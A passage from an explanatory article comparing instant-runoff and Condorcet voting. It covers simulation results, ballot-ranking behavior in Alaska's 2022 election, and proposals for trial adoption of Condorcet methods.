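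They also point to a weakness in their distance rule. A voter at −0.5 who faces candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 may dislike the last one enough to rank the other two. In Alaska, most of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich, which suggests that many voters think this way. But 31% of Peltola's supporters and 36% of Palin's ranked nobody else, so it is also unrealistic to assume that every voter ranks all the candidates. Actual voter behavior probably lies between the two sets of assumptions.

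Voters might also rank differently under a Condorcet method. If they ranked more candidates, the original simulation would be closer to the truth. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this, because voters gain nothing from short ballots under IRV and many cast them anyway. Under a Condorcet method, candidates would have a reason to ask for short ballots. Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, although she had nothing to gain from it under IRV. If about 8,500 more of them had done so, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. That result would have hurt Palin's voters, most of whom preferred Begich to Peltola, but a candidate desperate to stop Begich might still ask for short ballots.

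The two rules can elect different people even when the average distances are similar. In Michigan, with four candidates, three clusters and all the added features, IRV and the Condorcet method chose different winners in about 35% of the simulated elections. IRV elected more people who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, while the Condorcet method elected more who were somewhat conservative.

That rate of disagreement is far above the roughly 1% in real American contests without a first-round majority. One explanation is that four randomly chosen citizens split the vote much more evenly than real candidates, who usually include one or two favorites. Another is that real fields lack the centrists who would cause the two rules to produce different winners. The simulations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

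### What the simulations leave out

Both simulations pick candidates at random from the voters and use the same candidates under both voting rules, so they don't show whether centrists would enter the race under a Condorcet method. If centrists would, the simulations underestimate the benefit of changing the rule. But if parties and donors would keep choosing the main contenders, the simulations overestimate it, because they include centrists whom no party would nominate.

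Simulated candidates also need no party nomination, raise no money and cannot persuade anyone, and their supporters care only about distance on a line. Cobler describes a bitter primary in Texas and the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country. A centrist without a party would have had to compete with that spending under any voting rule.

Stronger incentives to move to the center might also backfire. McCune and colleagues suggest that if Condorcet voting drew all the candidates to nearly the same position, voters would struggle to tell them apart and more elections might have no Condorcet winner. A third candidate might then see little reason to run, leaving a two-candidate race. Under Atkinson and Ganz's argument, a two-candidate race close to the median would count as a success, because the threat of a third candidate entering would have drawn the other two there.

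### A tested rule and an untested one

Supporters of IRV object that all these comparisons set IRV's record in real elections against predictions about Condorcet methods, which governments have hardly ever tried. Those predictions usually assume that voters and candidates will respond as the theory says they should, while IRV's record includes voters who rank only one candidate and campaigns that give bad advice. The objection is fair, since much of the predicted advantage disappeared in the simulations once McCune and colleagues let voters behave more as they do in real elections.

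Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) reports that, in the few places that have used it, IRV appears to bring more civil campaigns, more moderate candidates and winners more willing to work with the other party. But Atkinson and Ganz cite research that found little evidence of more moderation in Australia, which has used IRV for over a century, than in other democracies. These findings compare IRV with other systems in use, so they don't show how it would compare with a Condorcet method.

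The two camps largely agree that the next step is to try Condorcet voting. Foley and Maskin want states to experiment with it, McCune and colleagues would like to see a jurisdiction adopt it, and some skeptics would accept trials in private organizations and then in cities. A city trial could show whether voters rank more candidates and whether campaigns ask them to rank only a few. It would show less about polarization because, as Foley and Maskin note, local elections tend not to be highly partisan. Only a trial in a state with competitive party contests could show whether a senator in Portman's position would run.
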